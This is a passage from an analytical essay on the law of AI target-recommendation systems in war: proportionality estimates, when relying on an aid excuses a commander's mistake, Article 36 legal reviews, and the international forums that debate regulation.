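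A military that speeds up its targeting may have no time for such checks. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that time pressure a military creates for itself can't excuse a failure to take precautions. This is one reading of "feasible", not a settled rule, and a commander could reply that speed is a military consideration too. That reply is convincing when an enemy launcher is about to fire, but much less so for the reported 20-second checks in Gaza or the school in Minab, where the attackers had largely set the pace.

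### Proportionality and the estimate of civilian deaths

Proportionality concerns the harm a commander expects, not the harm that results, so it requires an estimate. Sari and Evans think an aid may supply it by calculating how many civilians a strike would probably affect. The commander would check that the figure was reliable enough, consider it alongside other evidence, and then judge whether the harm would be excessive. Delegating that last judgement to the system is much harder to justify. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so no formula can weigh one against the other. A commander who delegated the judgement would at least have to understand, review and accept the system's exact reasoning.

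Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, is more worried about the casualty estimate itself. The law compares a commander's decision with what a reasonable, trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that software can weaken the abilities this standard presupposes. An early casualty estimate can anchor a commander, who then adjusts only slightly even if new information points elsewhere. Commanders who keep accepting recommendations may also lose practice at making the judgement themselves. They could then make an unlawful decision that the figures seem to justify.

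Dorsey's main precedent is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers can approve a strike without asking a superior. Dorsey fears that the number also leads officers to treat that many deaths as acceptable. The limits of 15 or 20 deaths that Israeli officers described pose the same danger.

A single figure can also leave out what a commander most needs to know. Suppose an aid estimates an average of four civilian deaths from a strike on a building. The building may always hold about four people, or it may be empty nine times in ten and hold 40 people the tenth time. The average is the same in both cases, so either strike would pass a limit of five. But in the second case, the commander could usually avoid any deaths by first checking whether anyone is inside.

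Dorsey describes risks rather than measured effects, and people in the Israeli experiments were cautious towards software rather than deferential. Estimates worked out by hand can also anchor people's judgement. Dorsey agrees with Sari and Evans that a number can't settle the question, but disagrees with them about delegation. Sari and Evans hold that it doesn't matter legally how much of the thinking a machine does, as long as the whole task meets the legal standard. Dorsey argues that handing over part of the thinking may leave the commander less able to do the rest.

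### When reliance excuses a mistake

A commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not broken these rules, even if the attack kills far more civilians than expected. Relying on an aid can therefore excuse a mistake, but only if it was reasonable to rely on it.

In the fictional case, the aid displayed neither its uncertainties nor a clear rationale. The commentary on the card calls the deaths a "tragic outcome" and raises the question of whether the commander or the developers were responsible. Sari and Evans answer that a badly designed aid does not reduce the commander's duties. If the commander had no assurance that the aid met legal standards, did not understand its reasons and ignored other available information, the strike was a violation.

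By the same reasoning, a test of last month's model does little to justify trusting this month's. A mistake is also much harder to call reasonable if commanders had been warned that their intelligence was out of date. Commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike.

Only some violations of the laws of war are crimes. A state can be responsible for a careless strike, but an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knew that it would cause excessive civilian harm. British law punishes grave breaches, and an employee of a software supplier who helps someone commit one can also be liable. Proving what anyone knew could be difficult. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn that it may be hard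 to trace how a decision aid reached a recommendation.

Sari and Evans look to existing law rather than a new treaty. They want the British Ministry of Defence to work out what its legal duties require and to tell industry. The ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, gives almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law. They are right that blind trust in an aid is already wrong under existing law. But that law is less useful to an officer who wants to know how much checking is enough, and governments that decide this for themselves may set a low standard. Human Rights Watch fears that civilian protection will gradually decline as states accept less human judgement.

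### Whether Article 36 covers decision aids

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A missile that picks its own targets clearly needs this review. Software that merely recommends targets needs review only if it counts as a "means" or a "method" of warfare.

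According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that an aid built into a weapon platform is a means of warfare, and that an aid that influences how weapons are used is a method. The practical case for this view is that software that decides which buildings an army considers bombing may affect civilians more than the choice of bomb. A review also takes place before anyone uses the aid, whereas Article 57 applies at each strike, when an officer has little chance to examine a model.

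Sari and Evans define means more narrowly, as weapons and the equipment that weapons need to work as intended. They define methods as ways of using weapons, such as aerial bombardment. In their view, an aid that feeds into a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method, just as preparing slides for a commander on a computer is neither. They make this argument about a related rule, the duty to choose means and methods of attack that limit civilian harm, but the same definitions would keep most aids outside Article 36.

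They allow one exception, which is that the aid could be a method of attack if other units strike whatever it nominates with no decision in between. They also suggest that relying on an aid without assurance may amount to an indiscriminate "method of combat", which is in tension with their view that an aid is normally not a method.

The exception raises the question of what counts as a decision. If a 20-second approval is enough, a military can avoid review by adding a step that changes almost nothing. If the approval has to be a genuine judgement, lawyers can't classify the aid until they know how people use it, and finding that out is much of the work of a review. Blanchard and Bruun similarly warn that an aid can in effect become an autonomous weapon when its operator approves recommendations passively.

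The best argument against the Red Cross's test is that it is too broad. Weather forecasts and translation software also influence how armies use weapons, and lawyers who had to review all of them would have less time for the aids that matter. A state could limit the duty to software that nominates or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm. Sari and Evans give a good reason to examine such software early, however the law classifies it. Companies often develop military AI before a government asks for it, and a ministry that discovers a legal problem late must pay for an expensive redesign or risk breaking the law.

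Little state practice is public. Blanchard and Bruun wrote in 2025 that states and experts had yet to address the question systematically. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews, but these do not cover stand-alone decision aids.

Whether an update calls for a new review depends on what counts as "new". A review judges how a system will behave in certain conditions, so it no longer holds if retraining substantially changes the system's errors or if officers start using the aid on a different kind of target. Repeating the full review for every minor update would be wasteful, so lawyers, like testers, could approve a range of thresholds and uses in advance. Removing a human check should also lead to a new review, even if the software is unchanged, because under Sari and Evans's test that change could turn an aid into a method of warfare.

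### The international routes

Most diplomacy has concerned autonomous weapons. Since 2016, a group of government experts has discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states had extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

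Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover software that only recommends targets. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use reports about Gaza to argue that such software can displace people from legally important decisions, and urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

Blanchard and Bruun compare three ways for states to address decision aids internationally. States could add the aids to the existing talks, which would draw on a decade of expertise. But those talks are about weapons rather than AI, so states would have to either leave out most aids or expand the talks far beyond what they can handle. A separate process could go deeper, but it would need time and money and might produce rules that conflict with those for weapons. States could also cover aids only as part of military AI in general,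 which is flexible but tends to produce vague commitments. Several lessons from the weapons talks would still apply, including the need for clear chains of command, audit trails and procedures for investigating harm.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) set out general principles in a "call to action" in The Hague in 2023 and a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. Human Rights Watch complains that the abstract language of "responsibility" in such documents may obscure duties that states already have.

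In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to 2, that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The secretary-general published a first report on the subject in 2025, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. A second resolution, in December 2025, led to a three-day exchange in Geneva the following June. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices.

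In its June 2026 submission for that meeting, Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that people can keep up with the speed and scale of the systems and that the systems are reliable, explainable and traceable.

| Route | Does it cover decision aids? | What it would require | Is it binding? |
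|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks | Generally not | Work on a possible accord by 2028 | No new rules so far |
| Red Cross recommendations | Yes | Legal review of aids that are built into weapons or influence their use, and human judgement in targeting | No |
| Blanchard and Bruun | Yes | States consider a separate process, reuse lessons from the weapons talks and fund research | No |
| REAIM summits | Only as part of military AI in general | Broad principles of responsible use | No |
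| General Assembly resolutions | Only as part of military AI in general | Respect for existing law, and further discussion | No, although the underlying law is |
| Human Rights Watch | Yes, as its main subject | A moratorium, then strict conditions and public information about use | No |

The moratorium is the only one of these proposals that would stop a tool like Lavender at once. It fits the evidence in one respect, since no military has published how often its reviewers catch an aid's mistakes. But "the basis for targeting decisions" is a loose phrase, and the wording would need to make clear that an army could still use image-comparison software to check its target list for schools. A demand for full explainability could also rule out most learned models, including some that make fewer mistakes than people. Enforcement would be difficult too, because inspectors can't easily tell whether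 an analyst's list came from a model.

### States that oppose new rules

The December 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations record. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but said that this one risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That seems exaggerated, because the resolution mainly arranged a discussion and a summary, and more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has not produced a treaty.

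Advocacy groups mostly blame Russia for blocking progress in those talks. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop such weapons.

In a separate vote, the Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Four nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against it. The United States, Britain and France have promised that people will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. Their votes don't conflict with that promise, because the resolution covers more than the final decision.

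Opponents of new rules can argue that existing duties cover any technology, while a rule written for today's models could soon be out of date, and states that obeyed it might face enemies that did not. This argument is stronger than the fear of global governance, and it is a good reason to avoid detailed technical bans. It does less to justify keeping practice secret, because outsiders can't judge whether reliance on an aid was reasonable without knowing how the military tested and used it.

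Governments can take some useful steps without consensus in Geneva. A government can publish its view on whether Article 36 covers decision aids and which updates require another review. It can also work with other governments to develop common practices for testing, legal review and audits, as Human Rights Watch recommends. Britain could do both well before 2028, since it has joined the protocol and already requires new tests after every AI update.
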